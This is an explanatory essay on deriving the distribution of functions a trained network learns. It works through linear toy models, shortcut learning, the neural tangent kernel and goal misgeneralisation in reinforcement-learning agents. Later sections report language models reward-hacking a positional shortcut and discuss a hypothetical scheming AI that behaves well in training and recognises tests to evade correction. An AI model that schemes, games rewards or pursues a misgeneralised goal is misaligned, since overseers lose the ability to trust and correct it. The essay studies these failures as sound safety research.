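# Predicting the distribution of functions a neural network will learn from its architecture, initialisation, learning algorithm, loss and dataset

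## What does it mean to write down the distribution of learned functions?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Almost every training run starts from random weights, so two runs of the same program on the same examples usually produce different networks, which may give different outputs for inputs outside those examples. A training procedure therefore determines a probability for each function the network could learn, and these probabilities make up the distribution of learned functions. Some researchers in the theory of deep learning (the study of networks with many layers) hope to calculate this distribution from a description of the procedure, without running it.

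### The five inputs

A network is made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each signal it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The neurons form layers, and each layer feeds the next. The strongest modern networks have trillions of weights (Halverson, 2026, *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*).

In supervised learning, the setting that most of the theory deals with, each example is an input x together with a correct output y, its label. Five choices then specify the training:

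- The architecture is the number of neurons, their arrangement and the operation that each performs. It settles which functions the network can compute at all, one for each setting of the weights.
- The initialisation is the random draw of the weights before training starts, usually from a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero.
- The dataset is the collection of examples.
- The loss is a single number for how badly the outputs miss the labels. Squared loss, a common choice, adds up (output − label)² over the dataset.
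- The learning algorithm is the rule for changing the weights. Most such rules are versions of gradient descent: work out the direction in which the loss falls fastest, move the weights a little way in that direction, and repeat. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the direction from a small random batch of examples at a time.

Hyperparameters are the settings that researchers choose themselves. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the architecture, learning rate, batch size and initialisation method as examples. After training, researchers usually evaluate the network on a test set, which consists of examples not used in training.

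The architecture, initialisation, learning algorithm, loss and dataset are all known. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, group them under four headings, treating initialisation as part of the learning rule, and note that an experimenter can record every weight and gradient during training. They attribute the difficulty to the complexity that arises when simple, fully visible rules interact over many steps and dimensions.

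The randomness in training comes from the starting weights and, for SGD, the choice of batches. A computer generates both from a random seed, a number the experimenter can set. Training again with the same seed gives the same weights, at least on hardware that does its arithmetic in a fixed order. Training is therefore a deterministic map from seeds to weights, and the architecture maps weights to functions.

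### From weights to functions

A network's learned function is its input-output behaviour after training, on all inputs and not only those in the dataset. Different weights can compute the same function. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights, f(x) = abx, computes 6x both when a = 2, b = 3 and when a = 1, b = 6. The probability of a learned function is therefore the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it.

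Halverson first asks what a neural network predicts. For given weights, one can simply run the network on the input. But the weights are drawn at random, no draw is preferable to another, and each starts a different path through the space of functions. Halverson concludes that the object to study is the whole ensemble of networks. One describes an ensemble by giving the joint distribution of the outputs for any finite list of inputs. Halverson starts with the two simplest summaries, the average output at each input and the average product of the outputs at each pair of inputs.

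The ensemble is of interest mainly because the data usually do not determine the function. Networks tend to have far more weights than there are data points, and *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains that infinitely many weight settings then generally fit the data perfectly. On its account, the central question is which of these settings the training method finds. Inductive bias is a training setup's tendency to favour some functions over others that fit the training data equally well.

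*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a post on recent theory, illustrates this with an agent trained by reward to reach a coin that always lies in the same place. "Go to the coin" and "go to that place" earn the same reward in training, so if the coin is moved, the agent's behaviour depends only on the inductive bias. That bias does not always favour the function with the shortest program. The post's counterexample is the parity function, which checks whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. Its program is very short, but it is hard for neural networks to learn. *What are inductive biases*, an explanation for beginners, gives a plainer example of a bias, in which almost every function a learning process can learn keeps rising or falling far away from the data, whatever the data were.

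### The aim and its three obstacles

Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin, put the aim into a formula. Write w∗ for the weights at the end of training and f∗ for the function that the network then computes. They want

p(f∗) = p( f(x; w∗) | learning algorithm; training data ),

the probability of each learned function given the algorithm and the data. The architecture and the initialisation are missing behind the bar because they are already part of the set-up, and the loss is best read as part of the algorithm.

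They require f∗ to depend on the algorithm and the data "in a simple way", meaning that one can put in a new dataset or algorithm and evaluate the result without working through the training dynamics again. Without this condition, the problem has a trivial solution. There are finitely many seeds, so a program could run the training once for each seed and tabulate the results. With 64-bit seeds, this would take about 18 billion billion runs, and as many again after any change to the data.

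To show what stands in the way, Roberts and Yaida expand the trained function around the starting weights w₀. If one pretends for legibility that the weights are a single number, the expansion reads

f(x; w∗) = f(x; w₀) + (w∗ − w₀) f′ + ½ (w∗ − w₀)² f″ + …,

where f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, taken at w₀.

The series generally has infinitely many terms, and one needs more of them the further the weights move in training. Even in the two-weight network abx, the change in the output includes the product of the changes in a and b, which the first-derivative term leaves out.

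The next difficulty is that w₀ is drawn at random, which makes f(x; w₀) and each of its derivatives random functions of x. They all come from the same draw, so they depend on one another, and we need their joint distribution. Even the starting function can have an awkward distribution. For example, if a and b are normal, their product is not.

The end point w∗ depends on the starting weights, the function and all its derivatives at those weights, the algorithm, and the particular examples in the dataset. In general nobody has an expression for w∗, because the algorithm takes many steps, each starting where the last one ended, and the dynamics are nonlinear.

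Roberts and Yaida accept that the three problems together are intractable for an arbitrary function with adjustable parameters. They hope to solve them for deep networks because these have a special structure, which simplifies when the layers are very wide.

### One data point, solved completely

A much simpler model avoids all three obstacles and provides an example of a complete answer. The architecture is the linear model f(x; w) = w·x, which multiplies each component of the input by its own weight and adds the results. The initial weights are drawn from N(0, s²I), so each is an independent normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s. The dataset is a single pair (x, y), the loss is ½(w·x − y)², and the algorithm is gradient descent with learning rate η.

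The gradient of this loss is (w·x − y)x, so one step of training is

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η(wₖ·x − y)x.

Take the dot product of both sides with x, and it turns out that each step multiplies the error w·x − y by 1 − η|x|². The error therefore shrinks to zero for any learning rate between 0 and 2/|x|². Every step is also a multiple of x. The weights can only move along the line that passes through w₀ in the direction of x, and they come to rest where that line meets the condition w·x = y:

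w∗ = w₀ + (y − w₀·x) x/|x|².

For a new input x′ the trained model then predicts

f∗(x′) = y(x·x′)/|x|² + w₀·( x′ − (x·x′/|x|²) x ).

The first term is the same in every run. The second is a weighted sum of independent normal draws, so it is normal too, with mean zero and a variance of s² times the squared length of the vector in brackets. Hence f∗(x′) is normal, with

mean y(x·x′)/|x|² and variance s²( |x′|² − (x·x′)²/|x|² ).

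Suppose x = (1,1), y = 1 and x′ = (1,0). Then x·x′ = 1 and |x|² = 2, so the prediction at x′ has mean 1/2 and variance s²/2. With learning rate 0.25, a run that starts at w₀ = (0.6, −0.2) halves its error at the training point with each step, and its first three outputs there are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.85. It ends at weights (0.9, 0.1) and predicts 0.9 at x′. Another run, from (−0.3, 0.5), ends at (0.1, 0.9) and predicts 0.1. Both fit the training point perfectly. Every run ends at weights of the form (½ + u, ½ − u), where u is half the difference between the two starting weights and has the distribution N(0, s²/2). This gives the distribution of learned functions for all inputs at once, with u as the only random quantity.

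All five inputs affect the formula. The dot product x·x′ comes from the architecture and measures how far the new input points the same way as the training input. The normal shape and the factor s² come from the initialisation. If s were 0, every run would end in the same function. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (2024) shows that when the data leave the weights of a linear model undetermined, gradient descent can converge to any solution, given the right starting weights. The simplest choice is to start at the solution itself, where the error is zero and the weights never move.

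The dataset supplies x and y, though y affects only the mean, so an unexpected label shifts the predictions without spreading them out. The loss adds the requirement that w·x should reach y exactly. The logistic loss, often used for yes-or-no labels, has by contrast no minimum on a single example, so the weights would grow forever and there would be no final distribution without a rule for when to stop.

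The learning rate has cancelled out, but the algorithm still affects the result through the direction in which it moves the weights. If it moved the first weight twice as fast as the second, with the same data, loss and starting distribution, the final weights would average (2/3, 1/3) and the mean prediction at (1,0) would be 2/3 instead of 1/2.

Adding more data points changes little. *Neural Network Approximation* gives the end point of gradient descent on squared loss for any linear model with more weights than examples. The end point is the smallest weight vector that fits the data, plus the part of the random initial weights that lies in directions that the data don't constrain. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) describes the same point as the perfect fit closest to the initial weights. According to *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018), SGD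 also ends there if the learning rate is at most 1/|x|² for every training input x. So in this model the random order of the examples doesn't affect the learned function, and all the variation comes from the initialisation.

The linear model avoids these obstacles. Its output is linear in the weights, so the series stops after the first-derivative term. The starting function w₀·x is normally distributed. The end point has a formula, and a new dataset only changes the numbers in it. A linear model is too weak for most problems of interest, but its solution is still useful because Halverson's expression for an infinitely wide network has the same form, with another measure of similarity in place of x·x′.

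### Four readings of "writing down"

Researchers who talk of knowing the distribution can mean quite different things by it, and the linear model helps to tell them apart.

The most literal way to write down the distribution is as a histogram, made by training the network many times with different seeds and counting how often each function comes out. This works for any setup that can be repeated enough times, but the number of runs needed is often large. In the example above with s = 1, it takes about 5,000 runs to estimate the mean prediction at (1,0) to within 0.01. A prediction above 4 has a probability of roughly one in 2.7 million, which is easy to calculate from the formula but would take many millions of runs to measure with a histogram. Counting whole functions one by one is infeasible unless a few of them dominate, because with only five yes-or-no inputs there are already 4.3 billion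 possible yes-or-no functions. The counting also has to start again after any change to the dataset. A histogram measures the distribution rather than predicting it, so it does not meet the goal, although every theory needs one to be checked against.

A closed formula counts as writing down the distribution, and it is what Roberts and Yaida have in mind. Unlike a table of numbers, it lets one see how the answer depends on each input. For example, y does not appear in the formula for the variance, so the variance does not depend on it. The line between a formula and a computation is a little blurred, since even the linear model with n examples requires a program to invert an n-by-n matrix, which takes time that grows as n³ by the standard method.

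That suggests a broader reading, in which the goal is any algorithm that takes the five inputs and returns the distribution using less compute than an equally accurate histogram built from repeated training runs. An algorithm that used as much compute as ten training runs would easily meet this goal if it matched the accuracy of a histogram built from ten million.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has set a similar standard for a related problem. ARC's *Competing with sampling* concerns the average output of one given network over random inputs, so the histogram would consist of inputs instead of training runs. The aim is to deduce an estimate from the network's structure that is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same computing time. In the post's example, an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold,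 each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ tries to find the combined probability. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the results.

ARC expects no such gain where there is no structure to exploit, and hopes only to match sampling in those cases. In 2025 it reported an algorithm for networks with random weights, and partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. None of this work gives a distribution of learned functions, but it makes the third reading precise enough to test. An algorithm that met the standard for training runs would fulfil the ambition, even if no human could understand the reasons for its answers.

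On the last reading, we write down the distribution of only a few chosen properties of the function, such as its error on a test set or the probability that the agent heads for the coin. Simon and colleagues defend a similar restriction. They foresee a theory that deals mainly in coarse aggregate statistics and argue that it should not try to describe everything, because a complete description would be too large to be useful. Deriving a property's distribution from the five inputs would achieve part of the ambition, but tallying the property over many runs would only produce another histogram, with fewer bars.

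The usefulness of such a theory therefore depends on which property it predicts. Suppose a theory perfectly predicted the error on a test set where the coin was in its usual place, as in training. An agent that pursues the coin and an agent that heads for its usual place would have the same error, so the prediction would not distinguish between them.

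## What would it explain when training goes wrong in a toy problem?

A network can fit all of its training examples and still get other inputs wrong. Suppose it is trained to tell cows from camels, and in the training photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network that responds only to the background makes no mistakes on these photographs, but it labels a cow on a beach as a camel. Researchers call the background a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in training but not in the cases that matter later. The animal's shape is the core feature, which predicts the label in both.

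The training loss is zero whether the network learns to use the shape or the background, so the inductive bias determines which function a run learns. The probability of learning the bad one is a property of the distribution of learned functions. A toy problem is a training setup small enough to analyse completely and rerun many times, so one can calculate that probability and check it.

### One training example with a shortcut

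Even the linear model with a single training example fails in this way. The first component of the input represents the background (3 for grass, −3 for sand) and the second represents the shape (1 for a cow, −1 for a camel). A positive output means "cow". The training example is a cow on grass, x = (3, 1), with label y = 1. The test input is a cow on sand, x′ = (−3, 1), whose correct label is also 1.

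Here x·x′ = −9 + 1 = −8, and |x|² and |x′|² are both 10. If the starting weights come from N(0, s²I), the formula for the trained model's prediction gives a normal distribution with

mean −8/10 = −0.8 and variance s²(10 − 64/10) = 3.6s².

At s = 0.5 the standard deviation is 0.95, and only about one run in five gets the sign right, though every run fits the training example perfectly.

Training fails because the shortcut, the background, has an input value of 3, while the shape has an input value of 1. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (3, 1), so the background's weight changes three times as much as the shape's, and the output multiplies it by 3 again. A run that starts at zero ends at weights (0.3, 0.1). On the training example, the background contributes 0.9 to the output and the shape 0.1. On the test input, the background's contribution changes sign, so the output is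 −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. Some runs succeed because their random starting weights happen to offset this reliance on the background.

### Changing one input at a time

The table shows what happens when one of the five inputs changes and the others stay fixed, with one exception in the architecture row.

| Change | Input | Mean prediction for the cow on sand | Runs with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
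| None (s = 0.5) | – | −0.8 | 20% |
| s = 0.1 | initialisation | −0.8 | 1 in 80,000 |
| Background scaled from 3 to 1 | dataset | 0 | 50% |
| Extra example (−1, 1) with label 1 | dataset | 1 | all |
| Sign-based descent | algorithm | −0.5 | 32% |
| Two-layer diagonal network, tiny starting weights | architecture | −1 | none |
| Logistic loss, long training | loss | falls without limit | none |

Scaling the background down takes no information away from it, since it still predicts the training label perfectly. If the background takes the values a and −a, the formula becomes

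P(right sign) = Φ( (1 − a²) / (2as√(1 + a²)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At a = 1 the result is a coin toss for every s. Above 1 the shortcut usually wins, and below 1 the core feature does. Smaller starting weights therefore make failure more certain when a is above 1 and success more certain when it is below. Someone who had tried only one value of a could easily conclude that small starting weights are harmful in general, or that they are helpful.

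Sign-based descent moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction, up or down. It is a simplified version of Adam, the standard optimiser for large language models. Both weights start at zero and rise together, sharing a value t, until 3t + t = 1. They therefore stop at (¼, ¼), and the prediction is −0.5. (The steps have to shrink towards the end, or the weights would oscillate around the solution.) The shortcut still outweighs the other feature because its input is larger, but its weight is no longer larger too.

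In the diagonal network, each input passes through its own chain of two layers. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analyses a version in which the effective weight on each input is p² − q², with p and q both starting at α. This network can compute only linear functions, but its architecture affects which one it learns. The gradient on p is proportional to p, so p grows exponentially, and it grows three times as fast for the background as for the shape. When α is tiny, the background's weight is large enough to fit the data before the shape's weight has visibly moved. As α goes to zero, gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps) reaches the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Here that fit is (⅓, 0), which predicts −1.

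Woodworth and colleagues find that with a large α, the same network approaches the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is the ordinary linear model's fit, (0.3, 0.1). In the example, α = 0.01 gives −0.997 and α = 1 gives −0.80. The change of architecture therefore matters only in combination with small starting weights, and neither the architecture nor the small weights alone can explain the extra 0.2.

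Under the logistic loss, the weights grow without bound in the direction (3, 1), so the output for the cow on sand eventually becomes negative whatever the starting weights were. Under squared loss, the random initialisation prevented this in one run in five.

The extra example removes the failure by leaving only one solution. The conditions 3a + b = 1 and −a + b = 1 force the weights (a, b) to be (0, 1), so the model ignores the background and predicts 1 in every run. Under squared loss, the two features don't need to disagree in the extra example. A second cow on slightly less grass, (2, 1) with label 1, also forces the weights to be (0, 1), because only a model that ignores the background can give both cows exactly the same output.

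The logistic loss does not require equal outputs. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) recalls the known result that gradient descent on this loss finds the direction that separates the classes with the widest margin. With (2, 1) as the extra example, that direction is (2, 1), and every run classifies the cow on sand as a camel. With (−1, 1) as the extra example, the direction is (0, 1), and every run classifies the cow correctly. So the advice to add more varied examples would be sound for the other loss, but useless for the logistic loss unless the features disagree in the added examples.

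### What the formula adds to a histogram of runs

All the percentages in the table could also come from histograms of repeated runs. A thousand runs of the baseline would estimate the 20% success rate to within a percentage point or so, and a thousand more after each change would show which changes help. This is a good way to find causes in a problem that takes so little compute.

However, each new histogram covers only one more setting. The formula shows that the turning point is at a = 1 whatever the value of s, which no finite set of histograms can establish. We can also use the formula to find a remedy. Solving for how far the background must shrink for 99% of runs to succeed at s = 0.5 gives a value for a of about 0.35.

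The formula's advantage for rare outcomes matters here too. Set a = ⅓ and s = 0.25, so that the core feature is the larger one and nearly all runs succeed. The formula puts the chance of failure at about one in five million. Someone who trained 10,000 models would almost certainly see no failures, and could conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000. If each run produced a system that millions of people would use, the difference between these two statements would matter. (Estimating how often one trained network fails over many inputs is a separate problem.)

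A theory that produced such numbers for real networks would be very useful, but it probably wouldn't reveal the problem on its own. The formula gives the output at a chosen input x′, so someone must first think of testing a cow on sand.

### Shortcuts in controlled experiments

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built datasets in which they could vary a feature's predictivity and availability separately. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They controlled availability mainly by multiplying the feature by a constant, much as the background in the toy example is three times as large as the shape. They embedded one shortcut and one core feature in inputs with 100 components and trained models on 3,200 examples. They then compared each model's reliance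 on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier, since some reliance on an informative feature is reasonable.

When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was right less often than the other feature. The bias grew with depth. Linear models showed little bias, unlike in the one-point example, because the datasets differ. A whole line of solutions fits a single example, and the training method determines which one is learned. Thousands of noisy examples, many with features that disagree, almost completely determine a linear model's solution but still leave many solutions open to a nonlinear network.

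Hermann and colleagues also derived part of this result using the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks. The kernel is a function of two inputs that measures how much a training step on one changes the output on the other. A two-layer network of ReLU neurons (which pass on positive totals and replace negative ones with zero) favours the more available feature whenever that feature also has the larger product of amplification and average strength. A feature's average strength follows from its predictivity. By this criterion, the network favours a shortcut that is right 85% of the time over a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times as large. The same analysis finds no preference in linear networks.

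This derives a failure from the architecture and the data, but it gives only the direction of the bias, not its size. It also assumes tightly clustered data and relies on a quadratic approximation to the kernel. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) develops a similar measure of availability and finds that it rises with the strength of a shortcut patch added to images of digits. But the researchers identified which labelling the networks had learned by inspecting their predictions after training, and used the measure to explain the result afterwards.

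The same pattern shows up in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The network relied on the background more than the background's reliability as a cue justified. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved accuracy on birds in the "wrong" surroundings.

Vasudeva and colleagues trained a two-layer network to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2, changing only the optimiser between runs. Every 0 had a small red patch in the corner, and every 1 or 2 had a green one. When the colours were swapped at test time, the network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of the images correctly and the one trained with Adam 86%. The Adam network relied less on the colour shortcut, as sign-based descent did in the toy example. The paper's proofs, which treat simplified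 data and in part replace Adam with sign descent, give a richer mechanism in which different neurons come to respond to different features.

The benefit was limited on a harder task that joined digits to photographs of cars and trucks. The digit agreed with the label 95% of the time, and the vehicle always did. On the group of test images with the lowest accuracy, SGD scored 0.81% and Adam 14.17%, so both optimisers mostly produced networks that relied on the digit.

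### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

The example of the coin-seeking agent comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). They trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently and ran to the end, but it generally ignored the coin. They called this goal misgeneralisation and attributed it mainly to inductive bias.

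Success rates can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can get it without aiming for it.

More varied training helps, as it did with the cow on sand. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over only the last fifth of the level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. The amount of variation needed differs between tasks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in one corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse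 learned to seek the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough to move the cheese off the dish in about 1% of the levels.

A single example sufficed in the linear model because training continues until the model fits every example exactly. By contrast, a mouse that ignores the cheese in 1% of levels loses at most 1% of the possible reward, so training that only has to get within 1% of the optimum can stop there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the informative levels are rarer than the tolerated shortfall in reward, some acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal. They say explicitly that they characterise the possibility of failure and don't model the inductive bias. Their theorem therefore can't explain why the thresholds in the two mazes differ by a factor of ten. A distribution of learned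 functions would explain differences of this kind.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem, apparently following colour more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied this behaviour over repeated runs in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They simplified the maze until a training run took 40 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and trained over 1,000 agents.

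When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, although they differed only in random seed. The computer stores yellow as red plus green, and each agent seems to have learned, more or less arbitrarily, to detect the goal through one of those two channels. An agent that relied on the green channel would go to the green line and appear to care about shape. This is a good causal explanation, found using histograms and changes to the test. However, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

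Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. One case in 512 is compatible with any rate from about one in 90 to one in 20,000, and even that range overstates the precision of the estimate, because the researchers were looking for oddities. The 512 runs took roughly two weeks on a single processor and would have taken more than two years in the original maze.

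Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to a formula. They trained 298 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, some of them on one goal and then another, and tested each with 276 pairs of objects. Their model gives each agent ten hidden numbers, w, which determine how much it values each feature. Training on a goal changes them to

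w = w₀ + (1/τ − w₀·v) v/|v|²,

where v describes the goal's features, weighted by how strongly each attracts learning, and 1/τ is the value that a fully trained agent puts on the goal. This is the end point of the one-point linear model, with v in place of the input and 1/τ in place of the label. So training on a red cross raises the value of other objects in proportion to their similarity to a red cross, and what the agent valued before survives in every direction that the new goal leaves alone.

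The model predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives that Brown and Young tried, and a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training generalised to those with two. But they fitted its 57 parameters, including those for how salient a cross is compared with the colour red, to the observed behaviour. A derivation would have to get these parameters from the network and the learning algorithm. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single seed, so the model gives a typical outcome for each training pipeline, and we can't use it to work out how much the seed matters.

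Similar failures are easy to produce in language models. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A. When they then shuffled the options, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 0.82 to 0.31, where guessing would score 0.25, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning but still selected A. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut, but Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine susceptibility, which has to be measured. They are surely right for now, since no existing theory would have predicted which models would use the shortcut.

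### Scheming and the counting argument

Some people who work on AI safety want such a theory because they worry about a failure with the same structure and much higher stakes. A scheming AI would behave well in training because that served some other aim, then pursue that aim once it was safe to do so. On the training data it would behave the same as an AI that had the intended goals, so the two would have the same loss.

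Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a large charitable funder's call for research proposals, lists the likelihood of scheming as a target for the theory of inductive biases. It notes that earlier discussions, by Hubinger, Carlsmith, Belrose and Pope among others, lacked strong theoretical underpinnings. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, criticises most current explanations of failures outside the training data as "post-hoc stories" that could not have predicted them. It asks for the simplest toy settings in which a failure is the most probable way to generalise, of which the cow on sand is a very modest example.

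Corrective training can appear to work better than it does. When Mishra and colleagues then trained their models with shuffled options, a model could stop favouring option A on the mathematics questions but still favour it on questions from other subjects.

The best-known argument about the probability of scheming is based on counting, and Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming presents it roughly as follows. The intended goals are fairly specific, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them would give it a reason to behave well in training. There are therefore many more possible schemers than possible well-intentioned AIs, so training is likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the large number of possible schemers is only a reason to take the possibility of scheming seriously.

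Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks never generalise. Among the functions that fit a training set, those that give nonsense on new inputs vastly outnumber those that generalise. Defenders of the argument answer that one should count weight settings or programs instead of functions, since functions that generalise may make up a far larger share when counted this way.

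In the one-point example, all the solutions lie on the line 3a + b = 1. Those with a below 1/6 classify the cow on sand correctly and those with a above 1/6 don't. Both parts of the line are infinitely long, so we can't predict the success rate by counting solutions. Training succeeds in 20% of runs, 32%, or one in 80,000, depending on the starting weights and the algorithm, even though the line of solutions is the same each time. To predict the rate, we need to know how likely training is to end on each part of the line.

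I think Belrose and Pope are therefore right that a bare count is no evidence about what training will find.

Their argument also has a gap. Networks generalise well on ordinary test sets, which shows that training strongly favours some functions. But an ordinary test set can't distinguish a schemer from an honest system, so good generalisation doesn't show which of the two training favours. Both sides make claims about the distribution of learned functions, but neither can calculate it.

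### Would experiments do better?

Open Philanthropy says in its call that, wherever possible, it is more sensible to answer questions about today's language models by thorough experiments than by mathematics. The record so far supports this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made a large difference, and Mishra and colleagues needed only a shuffled test to reveal the preference for option A. A theorist working from the five inputs could not have predicted either result.

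The call makes an exception for questions that would require an exhaustive search over inputs or outputs, and predicts that these will become more pressing as models improve and people have reason to distrust the models' answers. Experiments are also poorly suited to questions about retraining. A developer can run a million tests on one large model, but can't afford to train it a thousand times to find out whether its good behaviour was typical or lucky. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour might not hold after retraining with another seed.

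A harsher objection is that the science would do little for safety even if it succeeded. Engineers usually fix a shortcut by adding examples in which the shortcut and the intended feature predict different labels, and they knew to do this without a formula. People worry most about failures nobody has thought to describe, and a formula can't give the probability of a behaviour nobody has defined. The exact results also concern models so small that their failures harm no one, and by the time a theory applied to the largest models, developers might be training them differently.

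UK AISI answers that a theory of training would let developers predict which settings lead to harmful behaviour and intervene before paying for a run. That would be valuable, but it describes a finished theory. For shortcuts that developers have already identified and can easily test for, the objection seems correct, and experiments will remain the better tool. The objection is much weaker for scheming. Adding a test to the training data may not help there, because a schemer that recognised the test would behave well in it and so learn nothing from it. A developer would therefore want to know before training how likely it was to produce a schemer, and could not learn this from any number of passed tests.

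## How far can the distribution be derived for very wide networks?

All three obstacles that the linear model avoids are present in an ordinary neural network, but they disappear as the number of neurons in each layer goes to infinity. In this infinite-width limit, one can write down the exact distribution of learned functions for a deep, nonlinear network trained on a finite dataset with squared loss. Real networks have finite width, so the usefulness of this result depends on how well it approximates them.

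### A random network before training

Consider a network with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) of n neurons:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x).

Here wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, vᵢ is its outgoing weight, and φ is its activation function, such as ReLU. All the weights start as independent draws from N(0, 1).

At any fixed input, the output is a sum of n independent random terms with the same distribution, scaled by 1/√n to keep the variance the same at every width. By the central limit theorem, the output's distribution approaches a normal distribution as n grows, even if the individual terms are far from normal. Outputs at different inputs are correlated because the same neurons contribute to all of them, but by the same theorem their joint distribution also approaches a normal distribution. A random function whose values at every finite list of inputs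 are jointly normal is called a Gaussian process.

Radford Neal derived this result in 1994 and suggested that something similar might hold for deeper networks. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) derived a similar result for deeper networks, and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) added that finite networks in the literature may already be very close to the infinite-width limit.

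The covariance K(x, x′), the average of f(x)f(x′) over random starts, describes the whole process, since its mean is zero. For the ReLU network above it has a closed form,

K(x, x′) = |x||x′| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π,

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. For a deeper network, one calculates K layer by layer. The covariance at one layer gives the joint normal distribution of the signals entering the next layer's neurons, and averaging φ(u)φ(u′) over that distribution gives the next covariance.

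For the cow on grass, x = (3, 1), and the cow on sand, x′ = (−3, 1), the formula gives a variance of 5 at each input and a covariance of 0.14. The network's outputs for the two cows are therefore almost uncorrelated before training, whereas in the linear model their correlation was −0.8.

### Why training becomes linear

Suppose that training takes one small step on the example (x, y) under squared loss. Each weight moves by −η(f(x) − y) times the derivative of f(x) with respect to that weight. To first order, the output at another input x′ changes by −η(f(x) − y) T(x, x′), where

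T(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w)(∂f(x′)/∂w), summed over all the weights w.

This is the exact definition of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). T normally depends on the current weights, so it is random at the start and changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that, in the infinite-width limit, T is the same for every draw of the initial weights and stays constant throughout training.

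In the one-layer network, every derivative contains a factor 1/√n, so T is a sum over n neurons of terms of size 1/n. T is therefore an average over many independent neurons, and such an average is nearly the same in every draw.

Suppose training has to change the output by 1. If n neurons contribute equally, each has to change it by only 1/n. Moving a weight changes the output by about 1/√n times the movement, so each weight needs to move by only about 1/√n. With 10,000 neurons, this is roughly a hundredth of a weight's typical starting size. Such small movements hardly alter the derivatives, so T stays almost constant.

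The same counting applies to the expansion of the trained function around its starting weights. The first-derivative term has n contributions of size 1/n, which can add up to 1. The second-derivative term has n contributions of size 1/n^1.5, so it totals at most about 1/√n and vanishes in the limit. The remaining function is linear in the weights, though still nonlinear in the input. Researchers call this regime "lazy" training.

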